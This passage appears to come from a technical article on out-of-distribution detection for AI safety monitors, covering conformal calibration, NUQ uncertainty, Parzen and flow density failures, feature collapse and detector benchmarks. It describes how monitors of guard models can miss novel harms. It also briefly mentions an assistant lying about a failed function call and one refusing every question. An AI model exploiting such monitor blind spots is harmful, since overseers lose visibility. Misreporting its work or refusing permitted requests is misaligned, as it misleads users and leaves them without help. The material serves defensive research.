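The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the n calibration inputs and the new safe input is equally probable. Without ties, the new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so its chance of being among the highest k is k/(n + 1). Ties only make the test more conservative. The argument does not depend on the density estimate, so it holds even with a bad bandwidth or in many dimensions. It would also hold for a random score, which would flag safe and unsafe inputs equally often, so a valid p-value does not indicate how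 many unsafe inputs the monitor will catch.

With n calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). For 50 examples this is about 2%, so a monitor with a 1% limit would never flag anything. It needs at least 99 examples to flag an input. The 1% false alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets, and the actual rate depends on the set used to choose the threshold. It typically differs from 1% by about 0.3 percentage points with 999 examples, and by about 0.06 with 30,000.

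Exchangeability fails when safe traffic changes after calibration, as it seems to have in the intrusion data. It can also fail if the calibration set contains many conversations from a few users, or if the developer tries several bandwidths and keeps the one that looks best on the calibration scores. Calibrating the chosen bandwidth on fresh data fixes the last problem, but a monitor whose users keep changing needs regular recalibration.

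Even when the calibration data includes unusual conversations, false alarms can be concentrated among them. If 1% of safe conversations are in Swahili, a monitor that flags all of these and no other safe conversations has a false alarm rate of 1%. Calibrating separately for each language would limit the rate within each, but this requires collecting enough safe examples in every language.

### Separating ambiguity from lack of data

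Kotelevskii and colleagues' Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification (NUQ) combines the two reasons for rejection in one estimate of the chance of error, using the embeddings of an already trained network.

NUQ begins with the ordinary Parzen class probability of "unsafe", written η̂(x), which statisticians call the Nadaraya-Watson estimate. It is an average of labels, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, weighted by the kernel, so its reliability depends on how many labels lie nearby. For large training sets, the error η̂ − η is approximately Gaussian with mean zero and variance

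τ²(x) = C η(x)(1 − η(x)) / (N p(x)),

where N is the number of training examples and C is the integral of the squared kernel. The quantity N p(x)/C acts as an effective number of nearby examples. On the four-point line it is about 2.6 at x = 0.5 and 0.000005 at x = −5. The variance is then that of a single label, η(1 − η), divided by the number of labels in the average.

The last step turns this variance into a chance of error. Even a classifier that knew η exactly would be wrong with probability min(η, 1 − η). Using the estimate η̂ instead adds at most 2|η̂ − η|, and the average size of a Gaussian error with standard deviation τ is τ√(2/π). The total uncertainty is therefore

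U(x) = min(η, 1 − η) + 2√(2/π) τ(x).

The first term measures class ambiguity, which more data of the same kind would not reduce, and the second measures lack of data. In practice, NUQ replaces η and p with their estimates.

The derivation assumes that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same after training, even if the mix of inputs changes. A new harm whose embedding lies among thousands of safe examples breaks this assumption, but both terms would be small.

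For classification with a reject option, Kotelevskii and colleagues replace the factor 2√(2/π) with a quantile of the normal distribution, such as 1.645 for a 5% level, and reject an input if the sum exceeds the penalty λ. They prove that the rule's expected penalty approaches the lowest possible value as the data grow, at any point where the true density is positive. The proof doesn't cover regions where the training density is zero, because it requires the bandwidth to shrink slowly enough that the number of nearby examples still goes to infinity. *Computationally Lightweight Classifiers with Frequentist Bounds on Predictions* (2026) derives uncertainty intervals for a classifier based on the same kernel average and tests it on heartbeat recordings.

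### Why the lack-of-data term can fall

On the four-point line, the second term first shrinks as an input leaves the data, although dividing by p(x) suggests that it must grow. The values below are a new calculation from the plain formula, not results from the paper.

| x | Input density p | Probability of "unsafe" η | η(1 − η)/p | Lack-of-data term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.148 | 50% | 1.7 | 0.55 |
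| 0.5 | 0.181 | 2.5% | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.161 | 0.7% | 0.044 | 0.088 |
| −3 | 0.0011 | 0.0001% | 0.0012 | 0.014 |
| −5 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.009 | 0.040 |
| −10 | 1.9 × 10⁻²³ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 5.4 × 10⁷ | 3,100 |

From x = 0 to x = −3, the density falls by a factor of about 140 and η by a factor of about 5,300, so the ratio shrinks. It doesn't return to its value at x = 0 until about x = −5.7. With a 5% level and λ = 0.05, the reject rule turns away an input at 0, where there is a safe training example, and accepts one at −5, where the density is more than 400,000 times lower.

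This happens because NUQ substitutes η̂ for η. The variance formula requires the true probability of "unsafe" at x, which is unknown at −5. The estimate there is almost zero because of the Gaussian kernel's tail, the same effect that made the class probability overconfident. NUQ therefore calculates the reliability of the overconfident probability from that probability itself.

Comparing exponents shows where the problem occurs. For an input far from all the data and closer to the safe examples, the logarithm of the ratio is roughly

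(2d_safe² − d_unsafe²) / 2h² + constant,

where d_safe and d_unsafe are the distances to the nearest safe and unsafe examples. The ratio becomes very large only if the nearest unsafe example is less than about 1.4 times as far away as the nearest safe one. Inputs that are remote from everything usually meet this condition. An input moderately outside the safe class, on the side away from the unsafe examples, may not.

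The algorithms in the paper don't correct this, and the inference algorithm can make it worse because, to save time, it sums over only the K nearest neighbours of an input. If all K are safe, η̂ is exactly zero, and so is the lack-of-data term, however far away the input is, as long as the computed density is above zero. With K = 2 on the four-point line, the term is zero at x = −10 instead of 3,100. The algorithm for the reject option rejects inputs whose estimated density is zero, but a density of 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ passes this check. The accompanying code, *NUQ Uncertainty*, returns the logarithm of the uncertainty, which makes values such as 3,100 easier to handle without changing their order.

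Kotelevskii and colleagues choose the bandwidth by classification accuracy. They acknowledge that they are assuming the same bandwidth will also suit OOD detection, and report that it works well in their experiments.

One repair is to replace η(1 − η) with its largest possible value, 1/4, so that the second term depends only on the density and rises whenever the density falls. Ranking inputs by that term is then the same as ranking them by p(x). Another repair is to add the small constant δ of Dey and colleagues to each class density, which pulls η̂ back towards the prior. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the ratio on the four-point line still falls to about 0.004 at x = −2, but recovers to 0.38 at x = −3.

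### NUQ on text and images

Kotelevskii and colleagues tested NUQ on text with ELECTRA, a pretrained language model with 110 million parameters. They trained the model on small fractions of several datasets, because density is hardest to estimate accurately when labels are scarce. They compared NUQ mainly with four other methods: the highest class probability; a single Gaussian for each class; SNGP, which puts a Gaussian process on top of the network; and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random units switched off.

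In the OOD tests, NUQ beat the highest class probability and Monte Carlo dropout on all three benchmarks. It also beat the Gaussian detector on CLINC and ROSTD, two collections of requests to digital assistants, where the Gaussian sometimes did worse than the highest class probability. SNGP did somewhat better than NUQ on ROSTD but much worse on CLINC. On the third benchmark, where a classifier of film reviews had to recognise other text, including newsgroup posts and product reviews, the paper claims no advantage for NUQ over the Gaussian.

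NUQ helped less consistently when the task was to reject inputs that the classifier would get wrong. It did about as well as the highest class probability on paraphrase detection, and as well or better on judgements of grammaticality. On film reviews it was clearly better only with very little training data. With about 1.5% or more of the full training set, all the methods performed similarly.

CLINC has 150 classes and ROSTD has 12, whereas the film reviews have two. With many classes, the neighbours of an unfamiliar request probably carry several different labels, which keeps η(1 − η) well above zero. A guard model has two labels, and if most of its examples are safe, an input's twenty nearest neighbours would often all have the same label. The text results don't test this explanation, but they give little reason to expect the advantage on CLINC to carry over to a guard model.

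On images, NUQ's density estimate was much better at detecting an unfamiliar style than an unfamiliar kind of object. With a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, NUQ had an AUROC of 99.5% for detecting paintings, sketches and other renditions of the familiar classes. For photographs of classes absent from the training data, its AUROC was 82.4%, still the best of the methods compared. A new harm written in ordinary prose is closer to an unfamiliar kind of object than to an unfamiliar style.

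## Why can a new kind of input still receive a high density?

On the four-point line, a new kind of input at x = 2 would pass any reasonable density threshold, because the kernels are wide enough to fill the gap between the safe and unsafe examples. Cutting the bandwidth from 1 to 0.3 solves the problem on the line by lowering the density at 2 from 0.148 to 0.0026, while raising the density at 0 from 0.161 to 0.33. But an embedding often has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and narrow kernels then need far more data than anyone has.

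### How much data a narrow kernel needs

The expected squared error of a Parzen estimate has two parts. Smoothing error comes from averaging over a neighbourhood, and for a smooth density it is proportional to h⁴. Sampling error comes from chance in the training sample and is proportional to 1/(nhᵈ), because the number of examples within one bandwidth grows with nhᵈ. A wider kernel increases the smoothing error and reduces the sampling error. With the bandwidth that minimises the total error, that total falls as n^(−4/(4+d)).

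Halving the smoothing error requires shrinking the bandwidth by a factor of 2^(1/4), or about 16%. In two dimensions, this reduces the area under the kernel by a factor of 1.4. The developer then needs 1.4 times as many examples to keep the same number within a bandwidth, and twice that, or 2.8 times as many, to halve the sampling error too. In 100 dimensions, the same 16% reduction shrinks the kernel's volume by a factor of 34 million, so halving both errors takes 67 million times as many examples.

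These figures assume that the data vary in every direction. Embeddings may vary mainly along far fewer directions, which would make the requirement milder. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) suggests reducing the number of dimensions as a partial safeguard when using densities to detect novel images. But the reduction can remove the direction in which a new input differs.

A small average error in the estimated density isn't enough for novelty detection, because a detector has to rank inputs in regions where the density is very low. An error of 10⁻⁹ is negligible where the true density is 0.1, but it can make an input with a true density of 10⁻¹² rank above one with a true density of 10⁻¹⁰.

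### When all distances are nearly equal

Suppose each of a point's d = 1,024 coordinates is an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The difference between two such points has variance 2 in each coordinate, so their squared distance averages 2d = 2,048, with a standard deviation of 2√(2d), or about 90. The distance is therefore about 45, give or take 1, for almost every pair.

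A Gaussian kernel with h = 1 turns these small relative differences in distance into large differences in density. If two training points have squared distances of 2,028 and 2,048 from an input, the nearer one is only 0.5% closer but contributes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as much to the Parzen sum. With 10,000 training points, the average gap between the nearest and second-nearest squared distances is about 18, so the nearest point usually contributes almost the whole sum. The Parzen score then ranks inputs almost exactly as the distance to the nearest training example would.

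Widening the kernel to h = 10 makes the other points contribute to the density again, because the same gap of 20 now changes the height of a bump by only about 10%. But the bumps then merge into one broad hill, and the score measures little except distance from the overall mean.

A Parzen detector with either bandwidth would fail to flag an input at the exact centre of this cloud, although that input resembles none of the training points. These points lie about 32 from the centre, and the nearest of 10,000 is typically about 29 away. A new point from the same distribution is typically about 42 from its nearest training point. With h = 1, the Parzen estimate is therefore roughly 10¹⁹⁵ times as high at the centre as at an ordinary new point. A nearest-neighbour detector would also fail to flag the centre. Scaling every embedding to length one would rule out the centre as a possible input, but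 it would not rule out every point that happens to be close to many examples.

Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, simulated a milder version. Their in-distribution classes are Gaussians whose means lie 10 units from the origin, and their OOD inputs come from a Gaussian centred on the origin. The detector knows the true means and covariance, so it makes no estimation error. The detector accepts more of the OOD inputs as the number of dimensions rises from 100 to 1,000.

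A new kind of input can still receive a high density because random variation in squared distance grows with the number of dimensions, while the shift that distinguishes the input stays the same. In d dimensions, an in-distribution point has an average squared distance of d from its own class mean, and an OOD point has an average of d + 100 from any given class mean. The standard deviation of the in-distribution squared distance is √(2d), which is 14 at d = 100 and 45 at d = 1,000. The shift of 100 is therefore about seven standard deviations in the smaller space and about two in the larger one. Detection is also harder with a hundred classes than with ten, because an OOD point has more chances to fall close to one of the means.

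### House numbers and photographs

The best-known failure of this kind involves neural density models rather than Parzen windows. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on the CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow is a normalizing flow, an invertible network that maps each image to a point in a Gaussian distribution, so the model's density can be calculated exactly. They then tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

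The results are in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values. Lower figures mean higher density.

| Images scored | Model trained on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, training set | CIFAR-10 | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, test set | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| SVHN house numbers | CIFAR-10 | 2.389 |
| SVHN house numbers | SVHN | 2.057 |

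The model gives images of house numbers a higher density than the photographs it was trained on. The gap is 0.997 bits per pixel value, which amounts to about 3,060 bits per image because each image has 3,072 pixel values. A detector that flags low-density images would therefore do worse than chance at detecting the house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern with two other kinds of density model, and with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. However, a model trained on house numbers doesn't assign a higher density to the photographs than to the house numbers. Under the CIFAR-10 model, images of a single colour received the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

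Part of the explanation is that house numbers are simpler. For any new distribution q and model p,

average of −log p(x) over q = entropy of q + KL(q‖p).

The entropy measures how varied the new data are, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) measures how badly the model fits them. *Resultant* (2024) describes this split as a representative analysis of the failure. The figures above allow a rough estimate of both parts. A model trained on house numbers needs 2.057 bits per dimension for them, and the CIFAR-10 model needs 2.389. The extra 0.33 bits are the penalty for using the wrong model. But before this penalty, house numbers need about 1.4 fewer bits per dimension than the test photographs because they are easier to describe, and this difference outweighs the penalty.

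Nalisnick and colleagues traced the house numbers' higher density partly to their pixel values. House numbers have about the same average colour as the photographs but vary less around it. They used a second-order approximation to show that this raises the house numbers' density under a restricted version of Glow, whatever the trained weights. Moving an image's pixel values towards grey also raised its density. They acknowledge that the approximation is crude, but it matches the example of the Gaussian cloud, where the blandest possible input had the highest density.

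*Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) attributes these high densities to reliance on a single fitted model, since many different models can fit the same training data. But Nalisnick and colleagues averaged the likelihoods from five separately trained models and found nearly the same gap between familiar and new inputs. Any benefit from using several models therefore probably has to come from measuring how much they disagree.

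### Typical sets or estimation error

A density is probability per unit of volume, so a small region can have a very high density and still contain almost no probability. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed this as the reason for their earlier result. When d is large, most samples from a d-dimensional standard Gaussian lie in a thin shell about √d from the mean, although the density is highest at the mean. They suspected that house numbers similarly lie in a region of high density but little probability in the model trained on photographs, which never generates anything resembling a house number.

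Their remedy flags densities that are too high as well as too low. An input is typical if −log p(x) is within ε of its average value, the entropy. In the cloud with 1,024 dimensions, −log p(x) at the centre is 512 below average, while its standard deviation is only about 23, so this test would flag the centre.

For image models, the test compares the average −log p over a batch of inputs with the average over the training data. The table shows the share of batches flagged, using thresholds that flagged 1% to 5% of in-distribution batches.

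| Model trained on | New images | 2 per batch | 10 per batch | 25 per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (Glow) | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet (Glow) | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Clothing (PixelCNN) | Letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Larger batches help when the two distributions of density differ on average. For the letters, the two are almost identical, so more data doesn't help. A monitor that evaluates one conversation at a time would have less data than even the smallest batches here. It could pool conversations from one user, but a single dangerous answer among many ordinary ones would then be harder to detect.

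Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject the typical-set explanation, which implies that house numbers have a high density under the true distribution of the photographs. They find it more plausible that this distribution would not produce a house number even in an infinite sample. If so, the true density of house numbers is zero, and the high density the model gives them is an error.

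They also consider the choice of the typical set arbitrary. In long sequences of ones and zeros where each entry is one with probability 75%, a typical sequence has about 75% ones. The typical set excludes the all-ones sequence, even though it is more probable than any other single sequence. Replacing one of the typical sequences with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly more total probability. The typical set's small size and high total probability therefore can't by themselves justify treating the all-ones sequence as out-of-distribution.

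A tiny error can be enough to make a model rank foreign inputs above genuine ones. Zhang and colleagues imagine a million genuine images, all equally probable, and 10,000 foreign ones that never occur. If a model moves 1% of the total probability to the foreign images and divides it equally, each foreign image has a probability of 10⁻⁶, while each genuine one has 0.99 × 10⁻⁶. The usual measures of a good generative model would hardly reveal the problem, since 99% of the model's samples are genuine and its average negative log-likelihood on real data rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8255. With 100 foreign images instead of 10,000, moving about 0.01% of the probability is enough.

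An experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives this view some support. They trained an existing type of image model to assign low density to particular foreign images and found that its likelihood on real images could remain high. The model was therefore capable of a better solution than ordinary training had found. But this training required examples of the foreign images, and a developer wouldn't have examples of an unknown harm. Zhang and colleagues also admit that the assumption that photographs and house numbers never overlap can't be tested.

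*Resultant* still called the failure unresolved in 2024. For a Parzen detector on embeddings, estimation error and the shape of the true density can both explain it. A few thousand examples in 1,024 dimensions guarantee large estimation errors. Even when the density is known exactly, a Gaussian cloud has its highest density at the centre, so a new kind of input that falls there still receives a high density.

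### Density depends on the coordinates

Changing the coordinates changes the densities, and it can even make them all equal. Suppose that x has a positive density p(x) on the line, and let F(x) be the share of probability to the left of x. Now describe each input by u = F(x) instead. The new density is the old one divided by the rate at which the coordinates stretch, F′(x), which equals p(x). Therefore

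density of u = p(x) / F′(x) = p(x) / p(x) = 1.

After the map to the interval from 0 to 1, every input has the same density. On the four-point line, the remote input x = −10 maps to about 2 × 10⁻²⁴, and the training example x = 0 maps to about 0.165. The map is reversible, so no information is lost, but a density threshold can no longer distinguish the two inputs.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue from this that the failures would persist even with unlimited data and a perfect density model. Whether an event is anomalous should not depend on the coordinates used to describe it, so a good method should give the same answer under any reversible change of coordinates. Density thresholds and typicality tests both fail this requirement. Le Lan and Dinh prove that changing a single coordinate can give the inputs almost any ranking by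 density. In two or more dimensions, another reversible change can swap the densities of an ordinary input and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. An outlier can therefore receive a high density even when the embeddings are known to follow, for example, a standard Gaussian.

Ordinary coordinates can mislead a detector in a similar way, although nobody designs embeddings to do so. In one of their examples, nearly all pixels are close to black, spread over ten units in each of three colour channels. Roughly one pixel in a thousand is white, confined to one unit per channel. The black pixels are a thousand times as common but occupy a thousand times the volume, so the two densities are equal. A perfect density model would therefore rate the white pixels as no more unusual than the black ones.

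Zhang and colleagues reply that an input whose true density is zero still has zero density after any reversible change of coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even slight Gaussian noise makes the density positive everywhere, and that deep density models already assign some probability everywhere. A Parzen estimate with a Gaussian kernel is also positive everywhere, so Zhang and colleagues' argument doesn't help a detector that has only the estimate, even if it is right about the true distribution.

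A ratio of two densities doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. A monitor could divide an input's density under a model of safe conversations by its density under a background model, such as one of text in general. This would also correct for the high density that simple inputs like the house numbers receive, if the background model also gives them high density. But the developer must choose the background, which amounts to guessing what new inputs will look like. Using a plain density threshold also amounts to guessing that new inputs are spread evenly over the encoder's coordinates.

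### When the embedding discards the difference

An encoder can also map a new input to the same features as training inputs. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) calls this feature collapse. Training a network to classify doesn't require it to preserve differences that don't affect the label, and discarding them can improve its accuracy.

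Their toy example has two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, both with mean 0 and variance 1. The label depends only on the sign of x₁, apart from a little noise, so the best classifier ignores x₂. The input (1, 1000) is about a thousand standard deviations from the training data, but an embedding that keeps only x₁ makes it look ordinary. Whether this matters depends on what x₂ measures and can't be determined from the labels. An extreme medical test result should raise an alarm, but an extreme temperature on a distant planet probably shouldn't.

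A guard model has the same problem with the lie about the playlist. Its training data contain no failed function calls, so the network could learn to classify them without representing whether a call had failed. An embedding from a general language model would probably retain more of this information than one trained only to separate safe from unsafe.

The remedy of van Amersfoort and colleagues makes the network respond to changes in its input. Their method compares an embedding with a centre point for each class c and computes a Gaussian kernel value K_c, which falls with distance. Training adds the penalty

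λ(‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)²,

where ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input and λ sets the strength. The penalty grows if the output changes too quickly or too slowly. A one-sided version that only discourages rapid change doesn't prevent collapse, because a network that gives the same output for every input satisfies it perfectly. On a simple two-dimensional problem, the one-sided version was clearly worse at expressing uncertainty away from the data.

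They say their explanation of why the two-sided penalty works is speculative. The penalty constrains the change in only one direction at each input, so in an input space with 1,000 dimensions the network could still ignore the other 999. The penalty is also harder to apply to text, because words don't vary continuously. A developer would have to apply it to the vectors that represent words, and a large change in those vectors may not correspond to a meaningful change in the conversation.

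Fitting the density to embeddings instead of pixels can also improve detection. Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, fitted a flow to the embeddings of an image classifier. Near the start of training, the flow separated CIFAR-10 photographs from images of house numbers, a pair on which the pixel models had failed, with an AUROC of 96.1%. The AUROC fell to 84.4% after about a thousand passes through the data, as the flow assigned higher density to both the photographs and the house numbers. They therefore stop training after a single pass, long before the fit to held-out photographs begins to deteriorate, so choosing the model with the best held-out likelihood would have produced a worse detector.

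The improvement also depends on the kind of new input. With a standard ImageNet classifier, Cook and colleagues' density score reached 98.2% on images of textures but only 72.5% on photographs of unfamiliar scenes. The classifier's highest class probability, a much simpler score, reached about 80.5% on both. Feature collapse would produce this pattern if the scenes share the features that the classifier uses for familiar objects, although Cook and colleagues don't test that explanation.

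### No score works against every new distribution

Even with perfect knowledge of the training distribution, a score for single inputs can't detect every new distribution. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, for any score based on the true density there is a different distribution that it can't distinguish from the training distribution better than chance. Many different inputs usually share the same score, so a new distribution can favour some of these inputs over others without changing how often each score occurs.

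In one two-dimensional example, the training data follow a standard Gaussian, whose density depends only on distance from the centre. Moving every point to the diagonal while keeping its distance from the centre turns the round cloud into a line. The distribution of densities under that Gaussian stays the same, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can detect the change. Similarly, an assistant that answered every question with the same polite refusal would be malfunctioning, but a monitor that embedded only the replies, one at a time, would score each of them as familiar.

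The theorem doesn't show that harmful outputs are among the undetectable ones. A detector using the true density would perfectly separate new inputs that occur only where that density is zero, but some errors are unavoidable if the new inputs overlap with the training distribution. The ratio of the new inputs' density to the training density gives the best possible test at every false alarm rate. Computing it requires knowing how the new inputs are distributed, which the developer doesn't know for a harm that nobody has yet seen.

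## How do density scores compare with other detectors on standard benchmarks?

No score detects every new distribution, so researchers compare detectors on sets of unfamiliar inputs chosen in advance. Density scores do well in many of these comparisons, but the detectors' rankings depend on the network, the training data and the kind of new input.

### What each detector computes

Most alternatives start from a trained neural classifier, which gives an input x one number per class c, the logit g_c(x). Softmax turns the logits into class probabilities P(c | x). The simplest detector flags an input when its maximum class probability, max_c P(c | x), is low. This maximum is not a density estimate, and it can approach 1 for inputs far from all the training data.

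The energy score also uses the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards:

E(x) = T log Σ_c exp(g_c(x) / T).

The temperature T is often 1, and a low score suggests an unfamiliar input. In a Parzen classifier the natural logits are log(π_c f_c(x)), so with T = 1 the energy score equals log p(x), the log of the input density. A neural network's logits need not have this form, because adding the same amount to all of them changes the energy score but not the class probabilities. On the four-point line, the log density at x = −10 is −52. Adding 52 to both logits would raise the energy score to about zero without changing the near-certain classification of "safe". Ordinary classifier training therefore doesn't force the energy score to follow the density.

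Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean is a Gaussian density in another form. The usual version uses one covariance matrix estimated from all the classes together.

The k-nearest-neighbour distance r_k(x) also corresponds to a density estimate,

p(x) ≈ k / (n V r_k(x)^d),

where n is the number of training examples and V is the volume of a ball of radius one in d dimensions. A larger distance always means a lower density, so both rank inputs identically. Unlike a Parzen estimate with a fixed bandwidth, this one widens its neighbourhood until it contains k examples.

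Ensemble disagreement requires several networks trained on the same task. With H for entropy, the uncertainty in a set of class probabilities, the score is

H(average of the networks' probabilities) − average of H(each network's probabilities).

If one network gives "unsafe" a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%, the disagreement is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If both give it 50%, the disagreement is zero. This score can miss remote inputs, and it isn't a density. Leaving out each point on the four-point line in turn produces four different Parzen classifiers, but at x = −10 all four give "unsafe" a probability below one in ten billion, so their disagreement is almost zero.

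Outlier exposure minimises

average loss on labelled data + α × average loss on outliers,

where the target for an outlier is an equal probability for every class. Minimising this separately at each input gives the same mixture that Meinke and Hein build from explicit density models, with α in place of their λ. Outlier exposure therefore learns a ratio of densities implicitly, with the chosen outliers as the background.

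| Detector | Extra data | Extra memory | Extra computation | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | None | None | None | Confident answers on unfamiliar inputs |
| Energy score | None | None | Almost none | Large logits on unfamiliar inputs |
| Mahalanobis distance | Labelled training embeddings | Class means and a covariance matrix | A few matrix products | Too much weight on unhelpful directions |
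| k-nearest-neighbour distance | Training embeddings | All the embeddings | A search through them | New inputs that land near old ones |
| Parzen estimate | Training embeddings | All the embeddings | A kernel for each one | No suitable bandwidth in many dimensions |
| Ensemble disagreement | None | Several networks | A pass through each network | Networks that make the same mistake |
| Outlier exposure | Example outliers | None | Extra training only | New inputs unlike the example outliers |

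The detectors differ greatly in the computing resources they need. In *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found that nearest-neighbour search over ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images used about 20 GiB of memory and took 16 milliseconds per image. With 1,000 classes and embeddings of 2,048 numbers, a Mahalanobis detector stores only about 6 million numbers, while nearest-neighbour search stores 2.6 billion if it keeps the full set of embeddings.

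### Parzen windows on a network's features

Bishop could apply a Parzen estimate directly to his inputs in 1994 because they had only 12 dimensions. In *Task-agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation* (2020), Erdil, Chaitanya and colleagues adapted the idea to deep networks by using many one-dimensional estimates instead of a single high-dimensional estimate.

Each layer of an image network has channels, which are grids of values that respond to particular visual patterns. Erdil and colleagues average each channel over the image and fit a one-dimensional Parzen estimate to that average on 5,000 training images, using a separate bandwidth for each channel. The final score is a weighted sum of the channel densities. They find the weights by training a logistic regression to separate training images from adversarial ones, which contain small changes designed to mislead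 the network. The method therefore relies on artificial outliers instead of real ones.

With a network trained on CIFAR-10, the method detected images of house numbers with an AUROC of 98.5%, compared with 98.1% for Mahalanobis distance and 89.9% for the maximum class probability. A further experiment with CIFAR-100 separated the effect of the Parzen window from that of treating channels individually. The table shows the share of OOD images wrongly accepted when the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, averaged over four image collections.

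| Features | Gaussian | Parzen estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All channels of a layer together | 24.5% | 30.0% |
| One channel at a time | 9.6% | 8.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from modelling one dimension at a time. The Parzen window did worse than the Gaussian when modelling whole layers, although the joint Gaussian also had the advantage of class labels. On single channels, the Parzen window was slightly better on average but worse on house numbers, where it accepted 17.5% of the images, compared with 12.0% for the Gaussian.

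Scoring each channel separately can also miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. Suppose two channels always match in training, with both at 1 or both at −1 equally often. An input with 1 in one channel and −1 in the other is new, but its density in each channel is normal, and so is any weighted sum of the two densities. The difference may still show up in other channels.

The same paper also tested a network that labels regions of brain scans instead of classifying whole images. With the network trained on one collection of scans, a Parzen estimate on the raw images had AUROCs of 17%, 39% and 62% on three other sets, while the channel method had 97%, 90% and 96%. This is the paper's clearest evidence that the choice of features can matter more than the choice of detector.

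### Why Gaussian fits sometimes fail

Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced the Mahalanobis detector for neural networks in 2018. It combines distances from several layers and slightly alters each input beforehand to make familiar and unfamiliar inputs easier to separate. Erdil and colleagues point out that Lee and colleagues tuned this alteration on a sample of the same OOD dataset they tested on. When Erdil and colleagues tuned it on adversarial images instead, the detector still did well on CIFAR-10.

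On ImageNet, Fang and colleagues report an average AUROC of only 55.5% for the Mahalanobis detector with a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and 90.7% with a vision transformer.

One possible cause is a shortage of data. A covariance matrix in 1,000 dimensions has 500,500 distinct entries, and image collections often have only about 1,000 examples per class. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski simulated this shortage in *Why Out-of-distribution Detection in CNNs Does Not Like Mahalanobis* (2021), using two Gaussian clusters as the familiar data and a third as the OOD data. With 1,000 dimensions and 1,000 training points per cluster, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell to about 50%.

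The local outlier factor stayed above 80% in the same simulation. This score compares the density of training data around an input with the density around the input's neighbours. A value near 1 is ordinary, and a higher value means the input lies in a sparser area than its neighbours. The method's success means the data still contained a usable difference that the fitted Gaussians had missed.

The advantage was much smaller on real images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the local outlier factor scored 92.4% and Mahalanobis distance scored 90.5%. With a newer network trained on ImageNet, both scored 98.1% on classes missing from the training set. Szyc and colleagues used only 50 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as familiar data in most of these tests, which may have made the tests easier.

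A shortage of data can't easily explain the 55.5% on ImageNet. With one covariance matrix shared by all classes, there are more than 600 training images for each of the 2,048 dimensions, enough for a fairly accurate estimate. An experiment by Li and colleagues points to a different cause. They modelled ResNet-50 embeddings with one Gaussian per class and gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix, which treats every direction alike. As they did this, the Gaussians fitted the familiar data less well, but their detection of new objects steadily improved.

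Mahalanobis distance gives the most weight to directions in which the training data vary least, but new inputs may differ in other directions. When Li and colleagues kept only the main directions of variation that worked best for a particular OOD collection, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the OOD images to choose those directions, and the directions that helped with one collection made detection worse on others.

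### Neighbours and kernel principal components

Yiyou Sun and colleagues proposed nearest-neighbour distance for deep networks in 2022. They scale every embedding to length one, so that only its direction counts. On ImageNet, Fang and colleagues report an average AUROC of 85.0% for this method with an ordinary ResNet-50, and 90.9% with a ResNet-50 trained to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart. The detector is the same in both cases, so the gain comes from the embedding.

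Fang and colleagues use kernel principal component analysis to avoid storing every embedding. A kernel k(z, z′) can be written as an inner product of transformed embeddings Φ(z) and Φ(z′). The method finds the main directions in which the transformed training embeddings vary, then scores a new input by how much of Φ(z) lies outside those directions.

This score is closely related to the Parzen estimate. With a Gaussian kernel scaled so that k(z, z) = 1, the squared distance from Φ(z) to the average of the transformed training data is

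1 − (2/n) Σ k(z, z_i) + constant.

The sum divided by n is the Parzen estimate without its normalising factor. If the method retains no directions, it therefore ranks inputs in the same order as the Parzen estimate. Retaining directions removes from the score the variation common in the training data.

Scaling the embeddings also raised the average AUROC here, from 50.6% to 87.5% in one version of the method. The best version approximates the kernel using 2,048 training examples on which the classifier has a low energy score, and it needs only about 83 MiB and 0.2 milliseconds per image. Choosing those examples at random reduced its AUROC from 91.0% to 87.2%. Its results still depend strongly on the kernel width, so it does not solve the bandwidth problem.

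The table gives average AUROCs on four collections of images from outside ImageNet: plants and animals, two sets of scenes, and textures.

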